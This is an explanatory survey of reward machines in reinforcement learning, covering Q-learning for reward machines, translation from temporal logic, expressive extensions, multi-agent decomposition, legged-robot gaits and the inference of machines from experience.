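# The influence of Rodrigo Toro Icarte's reward machines on later research

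## What is a reward machine, and what did the original work leave unsolved?

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that specifies the rewards in a reinforcement learning task. It reads events from the agent's surroundings, such as "picked up coffee", changes state to track progress on the task, and outputs a reward. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced reward machines in 2018, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that a programmer writes the reward function but the learning algorithm treats it as a black box, and reasoned that an agent might learn faster if it had access to the function's structure. Other researchers have since used reward machines with teams of agents and with robots, had agents infer them from experience, and had language models write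 them.

### Rewards that depend on the past

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state $s$ of its environment, takes an action $a$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes its total reward over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ reducing the weight of later rewards. Q-learning, a standard method, stores a Q-value for every pair of state and action, which estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the Q-value of $(s, a)$ part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value in $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far it moves.

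This works when the reward depends only on the latest step. It does not work for a robot that must fetch coffee and then take it to the office, if the state is only the robot's position on the floor plan. Entering the office earns 1 if the robot has already been to the coffee station and 0 if it has not, although the step looks the same in both cases. This reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on what happened earlier. A policy that chooses actions from position alone cannot express the right behaviour, because in the same corridor the robot may have to turn left before it has the coffee and right afterwards.

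A programmer could fix this one task by adding a "has coffee" flag to the state, and reward machines generalize that fix to other tasks.

### The machine

The definition starts from a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of events or facts that matter to the task. A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ looks at each step in the environment and returns a label, the set of those events or facts that hold at that step. In its simple form a reward machine then has four parts:

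- a finite set $U$ of machine states, one of which, $u_0$, is the start;
- a set $F$ of terminal states, which end the task;
- a transition function $\delta_u$, which takes a machine state and a label and gives the next machine state;
- a reward function $\delta_r$, which takes a machine state and a label and gives a number.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment published in a journal in 2022, also defines a general form in which each machine state outputs a whole reward function over $(s,a,s')$. A robot can then, for instance, receive a small penalty for every forceful movement. The 2018 definition attached these functions to the transitions and had no terminal states, but the two versions can express the same rewards.

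The reward machine for the coffee task uses three events: reaching the coffee, reaching the office, and stepping on a decoration, which breaks it. The machine starts in the state "no coffee yet". Reaching the coffee moves it to "has coffee" and gives a reward of 0. Reaching the office from there ends the task with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with a reward of 0. In all other cases, including when the agent reaches the office without coffee, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

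The agent now chooses its action based on the pair $\langle s,u\rangle$, its position and the machine state. Stepping into the office from the square next to it always earns 1 in "has coffee" and 0 in "no coffee yet". The next pair also depends only on the current pair and the action, since the environment's transitions are unchanged and $\delta_u$ determines the next machine state from the label. The reward is therefore Markovian again over pairs, and any standard algorithm can learn from it. However, the table must now cover $|S| \times |U|$ pairs instead of $|S|$ positions.

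### Q-learning for reward machines

Plain Q-learning over pairs works, but it wastes information. An agent that knows the machine can compute, after any step, what each machine state would have paid for that step. Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, uses this. It keeps a separate table of Q-values $q_u$ for each machine state $u$ and repeats three operations:

1. The agent takes action $a$ in $s$, observes $s'$ and obtains the label $L(s,a,s')$.
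2. For every machine state $u$, including those the machine is not in, QRM looks up the reward $r$ and the next machine state $u'$ that this label would have produced.
3. It updates every table:

$$q_u(s,a) \leftarrow q_u(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s',a') - q_u(s,a)\,\big]$$

If $u'$ is terminal, nothing comes afterwards and the term with $\gamma$ drops out.

Suppose all Q-values are 0, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the robot enters the office without coffee. It receives a reward of 0, so the value of that step in "no coffee yet" stays at 0. In "has coffee", the same label would have ended the task with a reward of 1, so QRM raises the value there to $0 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$. The robot has begun to learn how to deliver coffee before ever carrying any. Later updates pass this value back to earlier steps. If the robot later steps onto the square from which it entered the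 office, still without coffee, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the "has coffee" value of that step rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. Plain Q-learning over pairs would have left both "has coffee" values at 0 until the robot first took that route with coffee.

These borrowed experiences are sound because the chance of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$ is the same for every machine state $u$. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies to QRM with tables, which converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The guarantee does not hold when neural networks replace the tables. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, the main alternative, lacks this guarantee even with tables. It trains a separate sub-policy for each subgoal, and a sub-policy rewarded for reaching coffee heads for the nearest coffee station, even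 where another one would make the whole trip shorter.

The 2018 experiments used three small environments. In an office grid with four tasks, QRM soon solved all of them optimally, while the hierarchical methods settled on worse policies and plain Q-learning ran out of training steps. QRM also performed best on ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, as did a neural-network version in a box of moving coloured balls. All these runs trained on several tasks at once, and some readers concluded that the method needed this. Single-task runs in the journal paper showed that it didn't, though the advantage was smaller in the office grid.

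In the journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. A variant of QRM with one shared network averaged 9 laps per 1,000 steps, and a hierarchical learner averaged about 6. The standard algorithm alone was no better than random after 30 million steps. They also built a task that would be hard for their own method, a chain of checkpoints with a reward only at the last one, and the hierarchical learner outperformed their method on it. Updating every machine state also slows training, which took 49 minutes on the ten crafting tasks, compared with 1.3 minutes for plain Q-learning.

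Few of these ideas were individually new. Satinder Singh had defined tasks as sequences of subgoals in 1992. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove had written history-dependent rewards in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about order and time such as "never B before A". Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell had used finite-state machines to structure an agent's behaviour in 1998, though they kept the reward function separate. By 2018 several groups were translating logical formulas into automata and rewarding the agent when the automaton accepted. QRM's direct predecessor, by the same four authors, already learned the subtasks of a formula in parallel. In 2018 they added an automaton that is itself the reward function, can give different amounts of reward for different behaviour, and comes with a learning algorithm that exploits its structure without giving up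 optimality.

### Three assumptions

The original work rests on three assumptions that later researchers tried to remove. One is that a person writes the reward machine. Later researchers inferred the machine from experience or had a language model write it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also assumed a labelling function that makes no mistakes. If a faulty sensor detects coffee where there is none, the reward machine for the coffee task moves to its "has coffee" state and gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office without coffee. They called perfect event detectors unrealistic for many real problems, and wrote that even when a detector's failure rate is known, it was unclear what the next machine state should be.

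Finally, the task has to be a regular language, meaning a set of event sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. This covers many tasks, including those with sequences, loops, conditions, steps in any order, and prohibitions. The formal languages that people have translated into reward machines show most clearly what is covered and what is not.

### From temporal logic to reward machines

Drawing an automaton by hand is tedious. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, showed how to generate one from a formula. Their main example is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" (written $\Diamond$) and "always" ($\Box$). "Make a bridge by collecting wood and iron in any order and then using the factory" becomes

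$$\Diamond(\text{wood} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory}) \wedge \Diamond(\text{iron} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory})$$

Existing software turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads labels one by one and accepts or rejects the sequence. The automaton for the bridge task can have five states: nothing yet, wood only, iron only, both, and an accepting state that it enters when the agent uses the factory while holding both. Attaching rewards to the transitions, say 1 for entering the accepting state and 0 for the rest, turns the automaton into a reward machine. QRM then runs on it unchanged. Camacho and colleagues therefore proposed reward machines as a "lingua franca" that lets people specify tasks in whatever language suits them, including regular expressions, without writing a new learning algorithm for each language.

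In the worst case, translating an LTL formula of length $n$ produces an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in $n$, growing like $2^{2^n}$, although Camacho and colleagues report that the tools work well in practice. Alechina and Logan point out in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject that the automaton's size also affects the learner, which works on pairs of environment state and machine state. The translation covers only LTL requirements that a finite stretch of behaviour can permanently fulfil ("eventually reach the office") or permanently break ("always avoid zombies"), along with variants of LTL interpreted over finite runs.

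### Counting, stacks and stored values

No finite reward machine can express certain simple tasks, such as observing A any number of times and then B exactly as many times. A machine with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of As between zero and ten, say three and seven, because there are eleven possible counts and only ten states. It then treats both histories alike, so if it rewards three Bs after three As, it also wrongly rewards three Bs after seven. Adding states can raise the maximum count a machine handles, but no finite number of states is enough for every count.

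Toro Icarte and colleagues stated this limit in 2018 and noted that exceeding it would require external memory. In 2023, Tristan Bester and colleagues added one kind of external memory, counters. A machine with two or more counters can in principle recognise anything a Turing machine can, but the agent's table grows with the number of values the counters can take.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the machine a more modest memory, a stack, which is a list that it reads and changes only at the top. Each transition depends on the machine state, the label and the top symbol, and it may remove that symbol and put others in its place. In their example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and leave by exactly the route it came, which can have any length. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. If the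 agent went right, right, up, then "up" is on top, and the first move back must be down. The machine removes "up", finds "right", and requires a move to the left. These machines recognise the deterministic context-free languages, a strictly larger class than the regular languages.

The stack makes learning harder because the state now includes everything on it. With four directions and a path of 20 moves, there are $4^{20}$ possible stacks, about a trillion. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top $k$ symbols. In the maze, one symbol is enough because the next move back doesn't depend on anything deeper. Other tasks need more. In one test, the stack held between one and five paint stains and the agent had to order the matching amount of soap. Agents that saw fewer symbols did worse, and only the agent that saw the whole stack was optimal. One can check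 whether a given $k$ suffices by first solving the full problem, at least for episodes of bounded length, but doing so loses much of the computation saved by limiting the view.

In the maze experiments, the agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20, while the agent that saw the full stack learned only the smallest. A machine with counters did no better. It has to store the route as a single base-four number, and its updates were so slow that episodes probably hit their time limit, so its failure was partly due to implementation. On a counting task from Bester's own paper, the counter machine with QRM-style updates matched the top-symbol agent.

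In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) added memory by using a language from software verification. Engineers use the Runtime Monitoring Language to check a running program's events against a specification, which can store values in variables. This lets an event carry a number. For example, the agent reads "A, 7" and must then observe B, C, and D seven times, while the specification stores the 7 and counts it down. The specification can also compare stored values, so "if you saw fewer than $M$ As, go to C, otherwise to D" takes two branches however large $M$ is. By the authors' count, ordinary reward machines and counter machines both need more branches as $M$ grows.

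In their experiment, the number ranged from 1 to 10. The agent with the monitor learned all ten cases, while agents with counter machines failed above 3. This is better evidence that the monitor is convenient than that it is more expressive. They had defined events for the counter machines only up to 3, and because the maximum was 10, an ordinary reward machine could also have encoded the task, though at greater length.

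A second test supports the argument for pairing the environment state with the machine state. With the number fixed at 1, an agent that could see the monitor's state learned the task, but one that received the monitor's rewards without seeing its state did not learn it reliably. Because the monitor stores values, it may have infinitely many states, in which case the convergence guarantee for tabular learning no longer applies. It is still not known exactly which tasks the language can express.

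### Requirements over infinite runs

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, points out that reward machines cannot express requirements over infinite sequences and are in this respect weaker than full LTL. More memory does not remove this limitation. An example of such a requirement is "eventually reach a charging dock and stay docked forever". No finite stretch of behaviour can show whether a robot meets it, because a docked robot may still leave and an undocked one may still arrive.

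A reward machine can run forever if its designer leaves out the terminal states, as in the cheetah's laps. But an agent that maximises discounted reward may then fail a requirement that has to be met indefinitely. Suppose the agent is required to keep using a dock indefinitely, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step at a dock, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One policy uses a nearby dock for ten steps and is then locked out for good, for a discounted reward of about 6.5. Another spends ten steps travelling to a dock where it can stay forever, and collects about 3.5. The agent prefers the first policy, although only the second meets the requirement.

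So the objection applies more to combining a reward machine with discounted reward than to the machine itself. Shao notes that Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that LTL objectives can be translated into rewards from finite-memory reward machines if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of its discounted reward. By that measure, the robot that stays docked scores 1 and the one that is locked out scores 0. But QRM learns from discounted reward, and its convergence proof does not cover the long-run average.

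## How were hand-written reward machines applied to teams and robots?

Most researchers who applied reward machines to teams and robots kept the original assumptions that a person writes the machine and that the labelling function makes no mistakes. The new difficulties were dividing one task among several agents and controlling a walking robot's twelve joints many times a second.

### Dividing a team's reward machine

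A team can in principle learn with QRM as if it were a single agent, but the table then needs an entry for every combination of the agents' positions and actions, about two billion values for three agents on a 10×10 grid. Each agent can instead learn by itself and treat its teammates as part of the environment, but the best response to them keeps changing because they are learning too. Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by dividing the team's reward machine into a smaller one for each agent, so that each agent could train with no teammates present.

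Their main example has three agents and three buttons. Agent 1 has to reach a goal, but a red region blocks its way, while a yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green one blocks agent 3. Pressing a button opens the region of the same colour. A single agent can press the yellow or green button, but the red button works only while two agents stand on it. So agent 1 presses yellow, and agent 2 crosses the yellow region and presses green. Agent 3 then crosses the green region and joins agent 2 on the red button, and agent 1 walks to the goal.

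The team's reward machine has eight states. It moves from the start state to "yellow pressed" and then to "green pressed". Three more states record whether agent 2, agent 3 or both are standing on the red button, since either may arrive first or step off again. The last two states are "red pressed" and the goal, where the team receives its only reward, 1.

The designer chooses which events each agent observes, and an algorithm computes that agent's projection. The algorithm merges any two machine states linked by an event the agent cannot observe. If an observable event then leads from one merged state to two different states, the algorithm merges those two as well, so the next state is never ambiguous. For example, Agent 1 observes only the yellow button, the red button and the goal. It cannot tell apart the five states between pressing yellow and pressing red, so the algorithm merges them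 into one, leaving a projection with four states instead of eight.

| Agent | Events it observes | Its sub-task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow button, red button, goal | Press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
| 2 | All three buttons, and itself stepping on or off red | Wait for yellow, press green, stand on red until it works |
| 3 | Green and red buttons, and itself stepping on or off red | Wait for green, stand on red until it works |

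### When the sub-tasks add up to the team task

A careless division of the team's task can fail. Suppose a team must do A before B, but agent 1 observes only A and agent 2 observes only B. The projections reduce to "do A" and "do B", so if B happens before A, both agents complete their sub-tasks but the team fails.

Neary and colleagues gave a test that detects this. It runs all the projections side by side as one combined machine. An event that several agents observe must advance all of their projections or none of them, and the combined machine finishes when every projection has finished. The test checks whether the team machine and the combined machine are bisimilar, meaning that, from the start onwards, each can match every transition of the other and they always finish together. If they are, a sequence of events completes the team task exactly when it completes every sub-task. In the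 example, the combined machine accepts B before A and the team machine does not, so the division fails the test. Letting agent 2 observe A as well repairs the division, because its sub-task becomes "wait for A, then do B". A standard algorithm can run the test, and a designer whose division fails can let agents observe more events and try again.

The guarantee also requires that each agent can tell from its own position and machine state which of its events could be occurring, and that at most one event per agent occurs at each step. The method assumes that the agents do not affect each other's movements, which rules out collisions.

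### Training alone and acting together

During training, each agent runs QRM on its own projection in a grid without teammates. Agent 1 can press the yellow button, but nobody is there to press the red one, so the training program simulates the teammates. At each step where a shared event could be occurring, the program confirms it with probability 0.3. After pressing the yellow button, agent 1 waits a little over three steps on average for the red button and then practises walking to the goal. Neary and colleagues call this approach optimistic because the simulated teammates always do their part eventually.

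When the real team acts together, each agent follows its own projection and the policy it learned alone. An agent that detects a shared event checks with the teammates who share it, and their projections advance only if all of them have detected it. The agents need no other communication.

If the division passes the test, the agents' chances of success also limit the team's. Let $V_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ completes its sub-task when the whole team is acting, and $V$ the probability that the team completes its task. For $N$ agents,

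$$\max\{0,\;V_1+\dots+V_N-(N-1)\}\;\le\; V\;\le\;\min\{V_1,\dots,V_N\}$$

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.9, the team succeeds with probability between $2.7-2=0.7$, when the agents always fail in different episodes, and 0.9, when they always fail in the same ones. The lower limit falls quickly as the team grows, and is 0 for ten agents at 0.9. The $V_i$ also have to come from team play. Solitary training assumes ideal teammates, so an agent that succeeded in 90% of its solitary episodes may do worse with real ones.

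Neary and colleagues ran each experiment ten times on 10×10 grids, where a moving agent had a 2% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square. In the easiest task, two agents had to meet at one spot and then go to separate goals. Agents with projections learned this task more than ten times faster than a centralised learner, and a hierarchical method, whose agents learned to choose among given subgoals, did slightly better. With ten agents, those with projections quickly found a policy that completed the task, while neither the hierarchical method nor independent Q-learning found one in the allotted training time. In the buttons task, the policy learned with projections finished about 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical one. The researchers attribute that gap to the subgoals, which probably excluded the best policy.

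### Teams that depend more on each other

These tasks suited the method because the agents rarely depended on each other. Zheng and Yu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, objected that when agents depend heavily on one another, each projection can become almost as large as the team machine, which grows dramatically with the number of agents. In one of their tasks, three agents must get through a door that opens only while two of four buttons are pressed. Each agent has to track nearly every event, because two agents hold buttons so that the third can pass, and the third then presses a button on the far side to help the next one through.

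Zheng and Yu therefore stacked reward machines in levels. A policy at the top chooses a plan for getting everyone through the door, policies below it assign the plan's steps to agents, and policies at the bottom choose the agents' movements. The assignments can change during an episode, whereas a projection fixes each agent's role in advance. This method outperformed projections and two other baselines in three sets of tasks, but a person has to write out the possible plans as well as the final goal.

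The bisimilarity test can also reject divisions that would work. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) gives an example set in a flooded building. Agent 1 has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and agent 2 has to go through the door and start a generator. Starting the generator before the pipe is closed ruins the task, but agent 2 observes only the door and the generator. The sequence "door, generator, pipe" completes both sub-tasks but earns the team no reward, so the division fails the test.

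But that sequence cannot happen, because a one-way ramp stops agent 1 from going back to the pipe once it has unlocked the door. Corazza and colleagues let an expert state this fact in temporal logic ("after the door, never the pipe") and turn it into an automaton. Their relaxed test runs the automaton alongside both the team machine and the combined projections, so that impossible sequences no longer count as differences. The division now passes, with the same limits on team success as before. Every division that passed the original test also passes this one.

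The expert's fact also speeds up training. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, no later action can earn a reward, so the program ends the episode. Over 50 runs of the generator task, training the agents separately with this information took about a tenth as many steps as training a centralised learner. The gain depends on the expert being right, because a false statement about the environment could allow a bad division of the task.

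Often several divisions of a task satisfy the bisimilarity condition, and the best one depends on a map that nobody has seen. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) had the team learn which division works best during training. In their example, two of three robots must meet at headquarters, after which the team must visit two repair stations. The program generates ten valid divisions, preferring those that give each agent few events and similar workloads. Before each episode it picks one, favouring divisions that have recently earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried. All agents share one neural network, which takes the assigned sub-task as an input, so a robot that learns the way to headquarters under one division can use that skill under another.

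Shah and colleagues also dropped the assumption that agents don't get in each other's way. Both repair stations lie in a hazardous area that can hold only one robot at a time. A robot that has finished its sub-task there has no reason to leave, even if a teammate needs to enter. Shah and colleagues therefore let every agent observe the state of the team machine and gave it a small reward when the whole task was complete. Without information about the whole task, the robots largely failed. This approach requires agents to train together and share more information than Neary's agents did.

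The method beat two baselines in all five environments, including two kitchens from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. One baseline fixed its division of the task before training, using the same preference for few events and similar workloads, and the other gave every agent the whole task. The comparison somewhat favors the method because the method's curves show the best of the ten divisions at each point in training. Performance fell when the program considered very few or very many divisions. A person still had to write the team's reward machine.

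### Teaching a robot to trot

Walking robots need a reward machine to remember which feet they lifted last. When a four-legged robot has all its feet on the ground, the pair it should lift next depends on the previous pair. DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, used a machine with two states to keep track of that pair. The labelling function indicates which feet are in the air, counting a foot only if it is at least 5 cm up.

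In trotting, diagonally opposite legs have to move together. The machine stays in state $q_0$ until only the front-left and back-right feet are in the air, then moves to $q_1$. It returns to $q_0$ when only the front-right and back-left feet are in the air. It has no terminal states, since the robot should keep going.

On most steps, the reward is the distance moved forward, $\Delta x$, minus a small penalty for energy. When the reward machine changes state, the robot instead receives a bonus of $10{,}000 \times \tanh(\Delta x)$. A robot that moves 2 cm forward in one step receives about 200 if it switches pose, compared with at most 0.02 otherwise. The bonus is negative if the robot switches while moving backwards.

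The two conditions on the feet alone define the gait. If the designer replaces them with "only both left feet in the air" and "only both right feet in the air", the machine specifies pacing. If the conditions use the front pair and the back pair instead, it specifies bounding.

DeFazio and Zhang trained a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, on all three gaits, with five runs of five million steps each. They used a standard algorithm for continuous control with the machine state as an extra input, and not QRM. There were four baselines:

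- a robot with only the ordinary walking reward;
- a robot with the gait bonuses but no access to the machine state;
- the same robot with its last three observations as input;
- the same robot with its current foot contacts as input.

In trotting and bounding, the robot with the machine state collected reward faster and switched pose more often than every baseline. In pacing, the robot with foot contacts did about as well. The robot with the machine state did not travel the farthest, because it stuck to a gait.

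### From simulation to a physical robot

In the version published at a planning conference in 2024, *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang trained six gaits, two of which they describe as new, with machines of two to five states. A robot that earns a bonus for each change of pose learns to step as fast as it can, so they added a command that sets the minimum time between changes, along with a timer that the robot can observe. Without the timer, the reward would again have depended on something missing from the robot's input.

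DeFazio and colleagues tested what the machine state contributed by removing it. One comparison robot got nothing in its place, another got its current foot contacts, and a third got foot contacts and the last 12 time steps, about a quarter of a second. All three learned more slowly on every gait, with the largest gap on one of the new gaits, and the longer history did not help. So a robot may have trouble extracting from raw history what the machine state provides in a single input. The researchers did not compare their method with other ways of teaching gaits, arguing that none could handle arbitrary gaits without recorded motions, a model of the robot's dynamics or much manual work.

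In simulation, trotting used the least energy on most terrain, but pacing used less on steep slopes. The walking gait led to the fewest falls on every sloping or uneven surface except a gentle descent, though the robot walked at half the speed of the other gaits.

DeFazio and colleagues then ran all six policies on a physical A1 without further training. A person steered the robot along an outdoor concrete path with a joystick and changed its stepping rate as it moved. The robot followed the intended foot sequences and adjusted its rate. The demonstration included no counts of falls or errors, and the researchers did not study how to switch between gaits. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues, July 2026) later described gaits in Signal Temporal Logic, a temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, with adjustable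 constraints on safety and on how the legs synchronise.

### A robot arm that could not count blocks

A reward machine can help even when the reward does not depend on the past. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021), Camacho, Varley and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one red block on another using pictures from an overhead camera. A single picture contains everything the arm needs to choose its next step. If two blocks are on the table, it should pick one up, and if only one is, it should put down the block it is holding.

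A deep Q-learning network nevertheless did poorly, even with rewards for intermediate progress. The researchers had set up the rewards so that the best action always has a Q-value of 0. With two blocks on the table, the correct values were 0 for the best "pick" action and −0.147 for the best "place" action. The network estimated −0.073 and −0.090, which were so close that it sometimes chose the wrong action. When it also received the machine state as input, it estimated −0.021 and −0.152. Without that input, the network learned the task only when the picture made the stage more obvious, for example when one block was bigger or when the blocks changed colour once the arm held one.

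The difference was greater in a longer task, where the arm had to put three coloured blocks into their assigned bins. The network learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps when it had both the machine state and the progress rewards. It needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate with the progress rewards alone, and never learned a good policy with the machine state alone.

Camacho and colleagues built this reward machine from demonstrations instead of drawing it by hand. They made a state for each combination of features that appeared, such as "red block in the gripper", and a transition wherever one combination followed another. The distance to the goal in this graph determined the progress rewards. The method still required people to write the feature detectors, which *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) points out as a limitation.

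## Can an agent learn a reward machine that nobody gives it?

An agent can infer a reward machine from the events it observes and the rewards it receives, as long as those events are labelled correctly and the machine is fairly small. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can do this while still learning its policy. Their method, JIRP, assumes a labelling function that detects events, but the agent does not know in advance which events earn a reward or in what order.

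### Guessing a machine and correcting it

JIRP keeps a guessed reward machine and repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode of QRM with the guess. The environment supplies the reward for the current machine state, and the guess supplies the rewards for all the others.
2. The agent records a trace, which is the sequence of labels and rewards from that episode.
3. If the guess predicts different rewards for those labels, the trace is a counterexample, and the agent stores it.
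4. An inference program finds the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored trace. This machine becomes the new guess, and the agent starts learning its Q-values again.

This example uses the coffee task and leaves out the steps at which nothing happens. Suppose the first guess is a machine with one state that always gives a reward of 0. The agent happens to pass the coffee station and then enters the office, which earns 1, so this trace is a counterexample. A one-state machine still fits the trace if it gives a reward of 1 for every visit to the office. With that guess, the agent learns to go straight to the office, where it receives 0, and this gives a second counterexample.

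| Stored trace | Actual rewards | Guess 1: always 0 | Guess 2: 1 for any office visit | Guess 3: two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, office | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Office | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No one-state machine fits both traces, because it would have to give a reward of both 1 and 0 for reaching the office. Two states are enough. Getting coffee moves the machine from the first state to the second, and reaching the office gives a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second.

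Neither of these two traces includes a second visit to the coffee station, so the inferred machine might return to its first state when the agent passes the station again. It would then predict a final reward of 0 for "coffee, coffee, office", but the agent would receive 1. Adding this trace as the third counterexample would correct the mistake.

### Why JIRP looks for the smallest machine

If size did not matter, the inference program could give each stored trace its own chain of states. The resulting reward machine would reproduce every past episode but would be useless for predicting new ones.

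The convergence proof also depends on the size requirement. The true machine fits every trace, so the agent's guess, which is the smallest machine that fits, is never larger than the true one. Each new guess must fit the traces that refuted earlier guesses, so no guess is repeated. Since there are finitely many machines up to the size of the true one, the guesses eventually stop changing. The last guess must give the right rewards for every sequence of labels that the environment can produce, because otherwise the agent would eventually observe a sequence that refutes it. QRM then converges to an optimal policy.

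The last part of this argument requires episodes long enough for a wrong guess to reveal itself. Xu and colleagues proved that the following number of steps is always enough, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environment states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of states in the true machine:

$$2^{|\mathcal{M}|+1}(|\mathcal{A}|+1)-1$$

For an office grid of 9×12 squares, this bound is more than $10^{33}$ steps. The experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps. The bound covers the worst case, and most mistakes show up far sooner, so it doesn't help much in choosing an episode length.

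The proof also covers only the sequences that can occur in this environment. The final guess gives the right rewards for all of them, but it may differ from the machine a person would draw. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a building where the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee station. The smallest machine then rewards reaching the office and leaves out coffee, so it would give the wrong rewards in a building with a second entrance.

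### Finding the smallest machine

A reward machine with five states and four possible labels can have $5^{20}$ different sets of transitions, or about 95 trillion. Checking one machine against the traces is easy, but deciding whether any machine with at most $k$ states fits them is NP-complete, which follows from a result E. Mark Gold published in 1978. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

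One approach uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. JIRP builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with $k$ states fits the traces, starting with $k = 1$ and increasing $k$ until there is a solution. In the coffee example, the formula for one state requires the office to give a reward of both 0 and 1, so it has no solution. The formula for two states has a solution, which specifies the machine. SAT solvers handle many such formulas well, but Xu and colleagues found that the approach does not scale to large problems.

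They therefore also adapted a method that runs in polynomial time. It starts with a tree that has one state for each prefix of a stored trace. In the example, these are the start, "coffee", "coffee, office" and "office". The method then tries to merge states and keeps each merge that fits all the traces. Merging the start with "coffee" fails because the merged state would have to give two different rewards for reaching the office, but the other two states can merge into the start, which leaves a machine with two states. On harder problems, the order of the merges can lead to a larger machine than necessary, and the convergence guarantee is lost.

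### What happened in the experiments

Xu and colleagues used this faster method in all their experiments, so the results show how well JIRP works without its guarantee. They also inferred new machines only every 30 or 100 episodes, and reused Q-values from a state in the old machine when a state in the new one would give the same rewards for every possible future. These two shortcuts do not affect the guarantee.

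The two baselines were Q-learning with a flag for each event that recorded whether it had occurred, and a hierarchical learner with a sub-policy for each event. All results are averages over ten runs.

In the first task, a car had to drive to a destination while obeying the right-of-way. On ordinary roads it had to stop for exactly one time step at each intersection, and on priority roads it was not allowed to stop. It found out only at the end whether it had earned the reward of 1. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while both baselines' rewards stayed near zero for up to two million steps. The flags probably helped so little because they show that the car has stopped somewhere, but not whether it has already waited at this intersection. In one typical run, the inferred machine differed from the one the researchers had drawn but gave the same rewards for every drive possible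 on the map.

The baselines did better on the other tasks. JIRP learned four office tasks within 150,000 steps, while the baselines reached 60% of the best possible reward in 200,000. On four tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, JIRP needed 400,000 steps. For the baselines on these grid tasks, the paper reports 60% in one place and 50% after 600,000 steps in another.

### A machine that serves as memory

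The original group had published a different way to learn reward machines, also in 2019. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) describes an extended version. The agent can see only part of its surroundings, so it needs the machine as a memory rather than as an explanation of its rewards.

In their main example, three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The smallest machine that predicts these rewards has a single state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie. JIRP would learn that machine, so its agent in the hallway would have no record of whether it had pressed the button or which room it had already checked.

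A useful machine for this task has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. If the agent presses the button and then finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to "cookie in the green room".

Toro Icarte and colleagues find such machines by searching for one that narrows down what the agent can observe next. For each machine state $u$ and current label $\sigma$, let $N_{u,\sigma}$ be the set of labels that came next in the recorded traces. The method minimises the sum of $\log |N_{u,\sigma}|$ over all recorded steps, with a cap on the number of machine states. With a one-state machine, six labels can come next from the hallway: the hallway again, the orange room, and the green and blue rooms with or without a cookie. In the state "cookie in the green room", only four remain, because the green room must contain the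 cookie and the blue room must be empty. Each such step then adds $\log 4$ to the sum instead of $\log 6$.

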